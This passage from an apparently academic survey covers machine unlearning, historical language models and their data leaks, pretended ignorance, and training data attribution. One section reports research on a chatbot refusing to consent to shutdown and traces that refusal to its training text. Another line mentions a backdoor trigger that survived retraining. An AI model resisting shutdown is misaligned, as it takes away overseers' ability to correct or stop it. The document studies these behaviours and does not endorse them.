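Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, make a fuller argument for the same restriction. They would use "unlearning" only when the forget set is precisely listed and the result is compared with retraining, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They agree that concept sets are hard to draw up, but their main objection is that "forget X" is a request about what a model should and should not do, and only a policy can settle what it covers.

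A developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Nothing in the corpus settles this, so one developer might remove everything that implies the fact while another removes only direct statements of it. Yoon and colleagues point out that even with a formal map of related facts, someone has to choose how far to follow the connections. Similarly, a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or a discussion of a film based on one. King's publisher and a privacy regulator would probably choose differently without either being mistaken about the data.

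Removing the influence of a specific list of examples can also mean removing abilities that extend beyond them. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to remove their effect. If the only test is whether the model still answers those same problems, it can pass by refusing. It would still keep the general improvement in mathematics that it got from the solutions, which is part of their influence. The right comparison is with a model retrained without the solutions. The corrected model should lose the ability to solve new problems of the same kind if the retrained model can't solve them, but may keep it otherwise. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as mathematical reasoning. Deleting the whole concept set would remove too much, because the model would also lose what it had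 learned from textbooks the developer was free to use.

The argument works well for complaints about particular data. It is weaker against the idea of a concept set, because the policy choice is only in deciding which examples belong in the set. Once that is decided, S-full is a fixed list, and A(D∖S-full) is as definite as the reference model for the stolen solutions. If a regulator wrote down what "Stephen King" includes, a developer's claim to have matched the retrained model would be true or false.

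Part of the dispute is only about terminology. Yoon and colleagues could accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with a stated guarantee and a baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues find a similar pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", too vague because the labels could describe either the method or its outcome.

There is also a substantive disagreement over whether retraining gives people what they want when they ask a model to forget a concept. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer, or may make up a false one because it lacks the evidence. Their definition counts both as correct results. Even deleting the whole concept set would not always prevent the model from giving the forgotten answer. If the retrained model can work out the dangerous technique from the biology that remains, an unlearned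 model that matches it perfectly can too, and the developer will have met the definition without making the model any safer.

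## A corpus with gaps, a world without the concept, and pretended ignorance

The reference models described so far all come from the real corpus with some of it removed. But someone who says that a model "never learned" a thing may instead mean that it comes from a world where the thing never existed, or that it only answers as if it didn't know. We can distinguish these meanings by asking what year Tokyo held the Olympic Games planned for 2020. The answer is 2021, because of COVID-19. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as an example of what a model should get "wrong" if its knowledge ends in 2018.

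Suppose a developer wants a model that never learned about the COVID-19 pandemic. She could delete every document about it and retrain, which leaves a corpus with gaps. The remaining sports pages still put the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, so the model gives that year but can't explain why they were held then. With enough reports of empty stadiums and grounded aircraft, a capable model might work out that there had been a pandemic.

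In a world without COVID-19, nobody would have postponed the Games. A model trained on that world's text would say 2020.

The developer could also keep her existing model and tell it, or train it, to answer as if it had never learned about the pandemic. This is pretended ignorance. The right answer is again 2020, but the model has to give it despite having learned about 2021.

### Which world "never trained on it" describes

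The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of statements about what would have happened in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). He compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by their overall similarity to ours. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Lewis added in a later paper that the most similar worlds avoid large violations of the laws of nature and match our history exactly for as long as possible, so they usually depart from it shortly before A, through some small change.

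Lewis did not discuss training data, so applying his account to it extends what he argued. What would the image generator produce if it had not trained on pictures by the painter from the earlier examples? The closest such world matches ours until the developer assembles the corpus, when a line in a script skips her files. The generator then trains on the corpus with gaps, D∖S, in a world where she still painted the pictures, critics reviewed them and students copied them.

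Now suppose that she had never taken up painting. The closest such world departs from ours decades earlier, and everything she influenced can differ. The reviews of her work don't exist, her students learned from someone else, and galleries hung other pictures in place of hers. So "never trained on it", taken literally, describes a model trained on the corpus with gaps, not a model from a world without her style.

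A developer can make a corpus with gaps by filtering documents before pretraining, but nobody can collect the text of a world without a particular painter, because nobody wrote it. The older and more influential a concept is, the harder it is to imagine what that text would be like. GPT-2's developers could remove French pages from an English corpus, but in a world without French, English itself would be different, because it took thousands of words from French after 1066.

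Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close, plausibly including worlds in which the training program drew different random seeds. On his account, "the model would have said Y" is then true only if the model says Y in all of them. Most claims about a retrained model's exact words are therefore false, but claims about how likely it is to say something can still be true. The developer still has to decide first which pictures count as the painter's, because Lewis's account doesn't cover that.

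### Training on old text

Everything published before a recent concept appeared forms a real corpus whose writers lacked that concept. A historical model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Books from before 1931 have no gap where the electronic computer should be, because nobody was referring to one. Training on older text does not help with ideas as old as writing, so it offers little to proposed tests of machine consciousness that need a model that has never read about consciousness.

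Text from before 1930 is very different from the text people would have produced in the closest world without computers. By 2026, that world would have most of what people in ours have written since 1930 about other subjects. A historical model, trained only on the old text, lacks penicillin treatment and the Second World War as well as computers.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest such models, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Catalogue dates can be wrong, and an old book may have a modern introduction, so they also used a classifier to remove documents containing word sequences that looked out of place for the period. They transcribed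 scanned pages with older software, which makes more spelling mistakes, because recent software that uses a language model sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They also tried to keep modern language out of the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The example answers used in that training could contain only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Levine and colleagues had used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers at this stage, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles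 afterwards.

### How the researchers looked for leaks

One test measures a model's surprise on descriptions of events from different years. Surprise is the training loss, measured in bits per byte of text instead of per token so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. On nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*, talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in several historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

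A rise like this is weaker evidence than it seems because the cutoff may not be its only cause. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 on annals compiled later. The model's surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. The court chronicles in its corpus end in 1820, because those of the next reign were not compiled until 1856, so the corpus contained little about the twenty years before the cutoff. Surprise also rose for other models of older Chinese, including one whose training collection contained the test text. Some of the rise must therefore come from something other than the cutoff, such as a change in how the annals are written.

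Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about 1,744 of the events. Their relaxed standard required an answer to add some correct detail not in the question, and their strict standard also required the right year. The chat version of talkie passed the relaxed standard on 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% after it. Of TypewriterLM's two chat versions, the one with better strict recall scored 20.3% and 0.6%. Hardly any answers about later events met the strict standard.

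These leak rates are low partly because the models recall so little. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as the events it was supposed to learn, its 0.6% rate would mean that about 3% of the later events had leaked into its training. The same calculation gives about 1.7% for talkie. The true figures could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, since some of the passing answers may be lucky guesses.

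The known leaks are more informative than the rates. In 2026 Levine and colleagues reported that an earlier talkie with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and that the larger one had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to periodicals catalogued under their first year of publication. One was a series of reports on American minerals that began in 1882, and a later volume mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The other was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789 and is probably where an earlier version of TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

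### What a historical model can be compared with

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models did similarly on basic language and number tasks. The rest may have little to do with what people knew in 1930. In a separate experiment, training on machine-transcribed old text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same text, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

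Writing style also affects accuracy. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s, which hardly changed the knowledge needed to answer them. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%.

So a difference between talkie and a modern model does not show what effect a missing concept has. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked with talkie were afterwards less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute this difference to the training cutoff alone, because no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

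Programming is a better case for testing whether a model can acquire a concept its corpus lacks, since Python did not exist before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave historical models a standard set of Python problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The historical models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting solution, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Because the model learned this much Python from the prompt, the result is evidence about what it can learn from examples there, not about what pre-1931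 text implies about programming.

### Reaching general relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could develop general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence.

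The date leaves many of the ingredients in the corpus. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The corpus lacks the theory that connects them. A model finding that theory would be a clear example of inferability.

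In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation, which the discovery of general relativity required. He chose that example because Einstein had so few observations to go on. A model with a 1911 training cutoff would refute his claim if it discovered general relativity, whereas a model that proves a famous conjecture does not, because someone else had already stated what to prove.

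Failure would be much harder to interpret. Talkie, whose corpus runs to 1930, can barely write a line of Python, and a model that weak would probably miss general relativity even if the 1911 corpus contained everything needed to derive it. Success would also be doubtful, because one leaked document could explain it. TypewriterLM's leaks include facts from 1918 and 1919, and measurements during the eclipse of 1919 made Einstein's theory famous. A misdated scientific journal could easily contain an account of the theory. Luo and colleagues say that tests like this one need models without any leaks, and expect leaks to become a bigger problem as corpora grow.

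Other tests of rediscovery avoid training a new model. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking whether AI systems can independently reach known scientific breakthroughs. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But the model has still learned the concept and may recognize it from the new description, so it would be difficult to tell whether the model rediscovered the concept or remembered it.

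### Telling a model to forget

The easiest substitute for a historical model is a current model told to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. For most questions, they counted a success when the instruction changed the model's answer. The success rate was 82.5% for direct questions, such as who the US president was. For words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", which used to suggest a clock, they compared definitions, and 70% moved towards the older sense. The success rate was only 19.2% for questions like the one about Tokyo, where a later event affects the answer but does not appear in the question.

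Models trained to reason at length did better on those indirect questions, with about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that telling an ordinary model to think step by step could make it do worse. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 25.1% with step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Asking it to restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date raised its accuracy to 66.4%.

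Forecasting is a more demanding test because a model that doesn't know the outcome should also be suitably unsure of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and scored them with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the model's probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some questions had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and others after, and the models did far better on the earlier ones. Telling them to use only what people knew before 2023 closed 48% of the difference. The instruction worked best for business questions and worst for geopolitics, where the outcomes had received the most coverage.

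Human forecasters did almost equally well on both groups of questions, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. On questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Of the reasoning models' texts, 98.8% did not mention anything after the pretended cutoff, yet these models showed a larger remaining difference than the others (0.097 against 0.067). This seems to conflict with their success on Gao and colleagues' questions. One possible explanation is that a model can work out the definite answer to a question like the one about Tokyo, since the Games usually come every four years. But it has no similar way to work out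 how unsure it would have been about an election if it had not known who won.

That is a large part of why pretending differs from not knowing. To answer as an ignorant model would, a pretending model has to find everything that depends on the hidden fact and change each piece by the right amount. In Lewis's terms, it must work out the closest world in which it lacks the fact, without letting the fact guide it. An ignorant model doesn't have to do any of this. Even a model that pretended perfectly would only be suppressing what it knows, and a different prompt could bring the knowledge out.

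### Training on invented answers

Further training can build the pretence into the weights, so that it no longer depends on an instruction. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) ask what a model would say if it had never learned the knowledge to be forgotten. They have a model that has learned it invent a false answer, then write reasoning that leads to that answer. They train the model to prefer this invented response to its current one, and repeat the comparison as its answers change. On questions about real people, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and a score for how much the written reasoning revealed fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the facts to be kept was 0.81, compared with 0.79 before.

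Inventing answers can be a reasonable way to imitate ignorance. In the experiment by Thaker and colleagues described earlier, the model retrained without an author's data also made up an answer. But a model that never learned the answer will sometimes guess right. On a yes-or-no question where it has no other clue, it should be right about half the time. A model that has learned to perfectly avoid the correct answer would always be wrong, and anyone who noticed could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

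Training a model on invented facts can also reduce its accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the famous people in RWKU. With the three methods that used invented facts, Llama-3-8B lost 0.6 to 1.3 points of accuracy on facts to be kept for each point lost on facts to be forgotten. With methods that suppressed the answer or taught the model to refuse, it lost 0.3 to 0.5.

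The invented facts contradicted each other, which caused part of the trouble. One training passage might have Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Nearly half of the pairs of invented passages pushed the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. When Ye and colleagues made all the invented facts consistent, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 0.49 to 0.38, while accuracy on the facts to be kept changed little. Making only 90% of them consistent did not improve forgetting. A corpus from a world without King would not need this kind of consistency check, because it would contain no invented facts about him.

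The models also became more likely to make things up about other subjects. Llama-3-8B's score on a general test of fabrication, where a higher score means less fabrication, fell from 0.71 to between 0.38 and 0.45 after training on invented facts. Suppressing the answers instead left the score at about 0.66. There is no comparable reason to expect a model retrained without the documents about King to invent facts about anyone else.

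## Defining the concept's data by their influence

To delete the concept set, someone has to decide which documents express the concept. Research on training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, suggests selecting examples by their influence instead. The developer picks a behaviour that shows the concept, such as producing pictures in the painter's style, and removes the examples that contributed most to it. The reference model is then a draw from A(D∖G), where G is the set of removed examples. This could help with dispersion, because the page about "parfum" should get a high influence score if it helped GPT-2 learn French, even though nobody would have labelled it as French.

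### Measuring influence by retraining

Let b(D) be the average score, over random seeds, of models trained on D in some test of the behaviour. The leave-one-out influence of an example xᵢ is the difference that removing it makes:

infl(i) = b(D) − b(D∖{xᵢ})

The influence of a group G has the same form, b(D) − b(D∖G).

For a classifier, b can be the probability of giving an example its correct label. Vitaly Feldman's memorization score is the influence of an example on the model's answer to that same example:

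mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f ~ A(D) − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f ~ A(D∖{xᵢ})

A photograph of a cat that somebody labelled "chair" scores close to 1, because a model will hardly ever call it a chair without having trained on that label. An ordinary photograph of a chair scores close to 0. Cross-influence is the effect of training on xᵢ on the answer to some other example xⱼ:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f ~ A(D) − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f ~ A(D∖{xᵢ})

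Triantafillou and colleagues describe unlearning a concept as removing the cross-influence of the whole concept set on every example in the corpus.

Measuring these scores directly takes a lot of computation. For a standard error of σ, each of n examples needs about 1/σ² training runs without it, which comes to millions of runs for 50,000 images and an error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not, so every run gave information about every image. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,641 pairs in which one training image considerably raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended in this way on a single training image.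 In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Influence works very well for identifying what the model learned from in such cases, but they made up only about 3% of the test images.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how one trained model would change if an example were removed from its training data. The method is easiest to follow when the model is a single number. Suppose ten patients have an average blood pressure of 120, and one of them, patient 17, has a blood pressure of 160. The average is the number θ that minimizes the mean of the losses ½(θ − x)², where x is each patient's blood pressure.

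We reduce patient 17's weight in the loss by a small amount ε, rather than deleting her data, and calculate how fast the best θ changes. At the current θ, the slope of her loss is 120 − 160 = −40. The curvature of the average loss is 1, so θ changes at a rate of −40/1 = −40 per unit of ε. Removing her completely corresponds to ε = 1/10, which gives a predicted change of −4 and a predicted average of 116. The true average of the other nine patients is 115.6.

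For a network with weights θ and N training examples, the same steps give

b(D∖{xₖ}) − b(D) ≈ (1/N) · ∇b(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ)

Here ∇ℓₖ is the slope of the loss on example k with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, is the table of curvatures of the average loss, and multiplying ∇ℓₖ by its inverse gives how far the weights move. They move little in directions where the loss on the rest of the corpus curves sharply. ∇b converts the weights' movement into a change in the behaviour. A large model's Hessian is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

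The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, which is not true of large networks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarizes research showing that they can instead track roughly how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment near its present weights. This seriously limits their use in defining "never learned it", which concerns a training run that differs from the start. For example, Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

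Datamodels are closer to actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the corpus, record each one's output on a test example x, and fit a formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

f̂ₓ(D′) = β₀(x) + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in D′

The coefficient βᵢ(x) is the estimated influence of example i on the output for x. To predict the effect of deleting any group of examples, one adds up the coefficients of its members. Influence functions, in their usual form, also add up individual effects.

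### Allowing for the random seed

Removing one document from a large corpus usually changes the model less than using a new seed does. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore try to predict the whole distribution of trained models. They define the influence of an example xₖ as a measure of the difference between the results of A(D) and A(D∖{xₖ}). The measure can be the change in the average result, the change in its variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

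The choice of measure can change which example counts as most influential. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, if deleting a group of pictures made half of the retrained generators imitate the painter perfectly and the other half not at all, the average alone would not show that any one of them might still have her style.

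Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the finding that they predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. They argue that when training is noisy, even a good estimate of the distribution of results will correlate poorly with a few individual runs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of tracking an example's effect throughout a long training run. The proof does not assume that the loss has a single lowest point.

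*MAGIC* (2025) takes the opposite approach and fixes the seed, so that only a change in the data can change the model. This suits a dispute over whether certain pictures affected one particular generator, but describing what models trained without those pictures are like requires the distribution of models across seeds.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain models on many random subsets of the data, use the attributions to predict how each model will do on a test example, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results. A perfect method would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on random halves of a small set of Wikipedia articles. EK-FAC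 influence functions, averaged over ten models, scored 0.46. Noise from random seeds lowers such scores, but removing it here would raise the score only to about 0.48, by an estimate from their correction formula. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports 0.11 for its own method on a language model with 14 million weights, after a wide search for good settings.

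These tests used fine-tuning and random subsets, whereas removing a concept means removing related documents from a pretraining corpus. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues came closer to that case in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

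The answer varied widely with the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had it. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a sentence counted only if it mentioned both things the fact connects. At most 35% did in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. These figures come from a favourable set-up, in which the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a right answer and on a wrong one. Someone investigating a real model may not have such a pair of answers.

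### A thousand documents when twenty are enough

Even exact leave-one-out scores can fail to identify the documents that taught a model a concept. Suppose that 1,000 documents in the corpus describe a hazardous technique, and that a model learns it fully from any 20 of them but not at all from fewer. Deleting any one document leaves 999, so the model still learns the technique and every leave-one-out score is zero. The model fails to learn it only if at least 981 of the documents are deleted. A developer who looked only at the individual scores would conclude that none of these documents had taught the model the technique.

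Real learning is more gradual, but the hidden trigger that Goel and colleagues studied also survived retraining without most of the altered images.

Methods that add up leave-one-out effects have the same problem, because each of the thousand effects is zero. Datamodels fitted on random halves of the corpus would also give these documents coefficients of zero, because each half would contain about 500 of them, enough for every model to learn the technique. If the researchers used random subsets of 2% instead, each would contain about 20 of the documents, and about 9% of the time any given document would determine whether the model learned the technique. Its score would rise from 0 to about 0.09 only because the researchers had trained on less of the corpus. Models trained on 2% of the data would also be worse at almost everything else.

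The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with redundancy better. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes a family of attribution methods that treat training as a cooperative game and average each example's contribution over many subsets. For the Shapley value, imagine that the documents arrive in random order and that each gets credit for the change it makes on arrival:

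φ(i) = average over all orders of [b(Pᵢ ∪ {xᵢ}) − b(Pᵢ)]

where Pᵢ is the set of documents that arrived before xᵢ. In the example, only the twentieth document to arrive makes a difference. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the twentieth, so each gets 1/1000, and the scores add up to the full effect.

Feldman and Zhang suggest that influence measured on random halves of the data is close to the Shapley value, but the two differ in this example. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every group size, including 19 documents, while a random half almost never contains so few. Game theorists call the equally weighted average over all subsets the Banzhaf value, and here it is practically zero.

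Shapley values would be a sensible way to divide a payment among the writers of the 1,000 documents, but they are less useful for deciding what to delete. The developer could not tell from a score of 1/1000 that deleting 980 documents would be useless and deleting 981 would be enough. About 7 × 10³⁹ different groups of 981 would also work equally well. Measuring such a small score by retraining, with an error no larger than the score itself, would take on the order of a million runs.

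Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Two marksmen fire at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither shot caused the death. One response treats the two shots together as the cause, which corresponds to group influence. Another, well known in legal theory, counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. By that test, each shot is a cause, and so is each of the 1,000 documents.

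This second response gives the developer the right list in the redundancy example, but it works less well when a model can infer the concept. A capable model may be able to work out a toxic molecule from some set of documents that includes a school chemistry textbook, but not from the same set without it. The textbook would then count as a cause of the model's knowledge, no matter how many other sources in the corpus described the molecule more directly.

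### Influential documents about something else

Grosse and colleagues asked which training text had most influenced a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the 52-billion-weight model, one of the most influential passages was a scene from a novel in which a spacecraft's computer, Hal, learns that its crew must leave. Another was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. A third was an argument between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. In an 810-million-weight model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government. These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the chatbot's answer.

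A developer who wanted a model that had never learned to resist shutdown would hardly have put the desert story in the concept set. The list also depended on the size of the model, so it was not a fixed property of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and did not retrain without these passages, so the desert story may not really have contributed much. (They also found that influence could vary a lot between tokens in the same passage, which helped to inspire Rathi and Radford's token filtering.)

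Later studies found the same pattern in smaller models. For the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues tested on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. The method may have been picking the wrong sentences, or models may learn facts partly from sentences that don't state them. Deleting the sentences that mentioned both things, along with many that mentioned only the rarer one, lowered accuracy on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This is some evidence that other text matters, though the filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names.

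Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested this by retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million weights, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they ranked every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with "herself". Sentences that directly showed the pattern made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the patterns, and at most 34% for the other.

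They then set aside all the sentences that showed a pattern directly, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy on new test sentences fell further than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every pattern and all five starting seeds, with a median extra drop of about 12 points. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 sentences that showed the pattern reduced accuracy less than deleting the influential ones that didn't. Many direct examples remained in the corpus, so redundancy may explain part of that result. Some of the largest drops were for patterns that the models had barely learned before the deletion.

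At least in small models, text that is not about a concept can affect whether a model learns it. This supports using influence to find causes, but makes it a strange definition of the concept's data. Training without the influential text might prevent the behaviour, but it would also exclude text that nobody objected to. In this experiment the side effects were small. Deleting the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other pattern by a median of 0.3. But a hazardous technique that depends on ordinary chemistry may be much harder to isolate.

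### Choosing the test and the cut-off

Influence is measured on a particular behaviour, so the developer still has to choose which behaviour shows the concept. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring influence on a single answer favours training examples that resemble its wording. After they fine-tuned a model on data that included harmful opinions, it answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. For this answer, ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

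Kowal and colleagues measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a trait, in this case "evil". The leading topics were then criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. This is better for studying the trait, but the researchers had to define "evil" before they could look for the data behind it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a method for image generators, needs a similar decision. It defines a training picture's influence on a concept through the expected presence of the concept in generated images:

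p(c) = average over generated images x of Pr(c is present in x)

Someone has to decide when c is present. If c is the painter's style, they must again decide whether her teacher's look counts, this time in generated pictures.

The question may be easier to answer for the model's outputs, though. Judges can look at a few hundred generated pictures and say which seem to be hers, without sorting billions of training images or deciding whether a stranger's photograph of her exhibition counts. They may also agree about the outputs even if they disagree about the borderline training examples.

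The developer must also choose a cutoff for the list of influential examples. Feldman and Zhang selected their pairs using thresholds of 0.25 for memorization and 0.15 for influence. Dai and colleagues used 60,000 sentences and also tried 20,000. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores roughly followed a power law with a long tail, and that no small group of passages accounted for most of the influence, so there is no obvious cutoff.

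One could keep deleting the most influential examples and retraining until the behaviour disappears. Unlike deleting the concept set, this guarantees that the reference model lacks the measured behaviour, even if the model had been inferring the concept from other text. But the developer has to decide how much of the behaviour may remain, and a strong model might still show it until most of the chemistry text had been deleted from the corpus.

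### Using influence without defining the concept

Defenders of attribution can reply that it is useful even if it doesn't define anything. A developer whose model has an unwanted behaviour can rank groups of training data, remove the worst ones and check whether the retrained model is better. Kowal and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data that was half harmless and half flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting they tried.

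They also filtered a public collection of chatbot conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on a selected 5% of the data gave the same 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8. The best selection method takes little compute, because it measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction without estimating what would happen if the example were removed. This is much like classifying documents by topic, so the method's success only partly supports defining a concept's data by their influence.

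Attribution can also help a developer to imitate a reference model that somebody has already defined. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, start from the problem that many unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set without knowing how far to raise it. The right level is whatever a retrained model would have, and for examples that resemble the remaining data this may be no higher than before. Their method, datamodel matching, predicts the retrained model's output on each example x:

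h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in S

where f(x) is the current model's output and S is the forget set. They then fine-tune the current model to give these predicted outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

They tested the method on image classifiers. When they used a retrained model's outputs as targets, the fine-tuned model matched it closely, with less than 5% of the compute needed for retraining. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well. Memorization scores alone were enough when the forget set was random, but forget sets of related images also required the influence of images on one another. The result for related images matters more for concepts, because a concept's examples are always related. Even with these influences, the formula only adds up effects, so it cannot represent a rule such as "any 20 of these examples are enough to learn the concept".

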